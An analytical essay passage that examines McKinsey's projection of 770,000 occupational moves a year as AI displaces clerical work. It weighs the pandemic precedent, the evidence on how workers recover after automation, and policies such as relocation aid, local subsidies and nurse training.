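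Women hold a large share of both the clerical jobs that are shrinking and the care jobs that are growing. In its 2019 study, McKinsey estimated that women could get 58 percent of net job growth by 2030 if each occupation kept its balance of men and women. Office workers may therefore be readier to enter healthcare than the mostly male factory workers were.

Low immigration is the hardest difference to judge. Immigrants took many of the new jobs after 2010, and if few arrive, employers will have more reason to train displaced clerks. But in the exposed zones, immigrants and their children were also patients, pupils and shoppers, and some of those jobs might not have existed without them.

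### Is 770,000 moves a year realistic?

McKinsey expects an average of 770,000 workers a year to move to a different occupational group, 3.6 times the historical average of an implied 214,000 or so. About 788,000 workers a year made similar moves in 2019–22, and Gioino, summarizing the study, writes that this happened "without lasting damage". If the economy has handled this pace once, it can presumably do so again.

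However, 214,000 is too low to include everyone who moves from one kind of work to another. McKinsey counted 8.6 million occupational shifts between 2019 and 2022, or almost 2.9 million a year. *The upskilling imperative* reports that nearly a fifth of employed respondents to a late 2024 McKinsey survey had changed occupation since March 2020, which would be about 30 million people.

The smaller numbers probably measure net change. If 100 cashiers become aides and 60 aides become cashiers, 160 people have changed occupational group, but the net movement is 40. McKinsey derives its projection from the growth and decline of occupations, so a fair comparison with the past would also use net change.

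If this is right, another half a million moves a year would not overwhelm employers, because millions of Americans already change occupations. But the shift may be harder for workers than it sounds, because part of the 788,000 may have come from people retiring and new workers entering different occupations, without anyone changing jobs. If so, the figure is weak evidence that a 50-year-old clerk can become a nurse.

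The pandemic was also an unusually good time to change jobs. By the spring of 2022, employers had about 12 million openings, two for every unemployed person, and they competed for workers by raising wages in the lowest-paid jobs. Stimulus payments and generous unemployment benefits let people wait for a better offer. By contrast, the US economy lost jobs in November 2026.

Those moves were easier than the ones McKinsey projects. Restaurants and hotels cut staff while warehouses and delivery companies were hiring, and a waiter can learn to pack boxes in a few days, whereas most of the jobs McKinsey expects to grow require a credential. Warehouses took in many people then, but McKinsey expects warehouse jobs to shrink. Office workers could also take a job in another city and work from home, which is possible in few of the growing healthcare or construction occupations.

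Kutcher and Catlin concede that the pandemic surge was also shorter, lasting only "a year or two," while this one would last at least ten years. At 788,000 a year for three years, about 2.4 million workers moved, less than a third of the 7.7 million McKinsey projects over a decade. People who find it easiest to switch will tend to go first, so the later years could be harder than the early ones.

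The pandemic showed that employers can absorb many newcomers quickly when they are short of staff. A precedent for 2035 would need to show the same for people whose old occupation had permanently declined, when employers had plenty of applicants. The years after 2001 are closer to those conditions but much less encouraging.

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) uses an economic model to estimate that workers in occupations harmed by automation recover only about 20 percent of their wage loss by moving to better ones. The figure is higher for AI, about 25 percent, because thinking skills transfer between occupations more easily than manual skills. Automation tends to affect similar occupations together, which reduces the benefit of moving by about a third. For example, a bookkeeper might most naturally move to payroll work, which software is also taking over.

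### Moving people, or bringing jobs and training to them

Richard Florida, the urbanist who expects displaced service workers to find jobs in wellness, is more hopeful that workers will move. He told Gioino that people already move for opportunity, even to places whose politics they dislike. He mentioned Canadians who leave Toronto for Miami, and newcomers to Nashville who like living "in a blue city in a red state" and paying less tax.

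Florida's examples show that Americans still move, and that lower taxes and living costs can attract people as well as high wages do. But someone who moves from Toronto to Miami for the taxes probably has a good income already. The national moving rate fell to a record low while Miami and Nashville were attracting such people.

But he also says that manual work is spread across the country, while cognitive work is concentrated in big cities. Care work and much of construction are similarly spread out, so many displaced low-paid workers could find a job in a growing occupation without leaving their area.

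Governments could still help people who want to move, by paying their moving costs or by allowing more housing in growing cities. Giving $10,000 each to 100,000 households a year would cost $1 billion annually, which is small for a national program. But money is only one obstacle, since moving can also mean losing the help of a grandparent who looks after the children. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lost jobs to imports, offered relocation allowances for decades, and few workers claimed them.

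Moving also affects the people who stay. When a young family leaves a declining town, the school loses pupils and local shops lose customers. Autor and colleagues review research that found import competition reduced local tax revenue and public services, which made the affected places less attractive to new businesses. Helping people leave could speed up that decline, even if those who left were better off.

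The alternative is to bring jobs to places that need them. In 2019, McKinsey suggested that companies open offices in cheaper areas and that governments improve broadband so more people could work remotely. That advice looks weaker now, because companies can also give AI agents much of the office work that they can easily send to a small town.

Subsidies for local employers have a mixed record. Autor and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that such policies can improve welfare if some people can't leave poor areas and if productive firms make their neighbors more productive. But they say few researchers have tested whether these policies help places recover from foreign competition. Tariffs appear not to have restored jobs in the affected regions.

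Boston and Pittsburgh recovered from the loss of manufacturing partly by expanding healthcare and research, but both are large cities with major universities. Other cities are still trying to copy them, and Gioino describes new efforts to attract talent by building universities. Across all US metropolitan areas, new healthcare jobs fell far short of offsetting the drop in the employment rate that manufacturing losses have caused since 1980.

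Training people near home for local vacancies avoids some of these problems, because a cashier who trains at the local hospital doesn't have to sell a house or persuade a partner to change jobs. McKinsey's article on rural healthcare recommends more clinical education and gives the example of Covista, which trains health workers, and SSM Health, a hospital system. Together they provide teaching staff and places for student nurses to practice, both of which nursing schools lack.

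Training helps only if a nearby employer can afford to hire the graduates, so a town whose hospital closes would gain little from a nursing course. Covista sells courses and McKinsey sells advice to hospitals, so both have a financial interest in such training. Still, training nurses carries less risk than subsidizing a new industry, because healthcare employers would need them even if AI displaced far fewer clerks than McKinsey expects.
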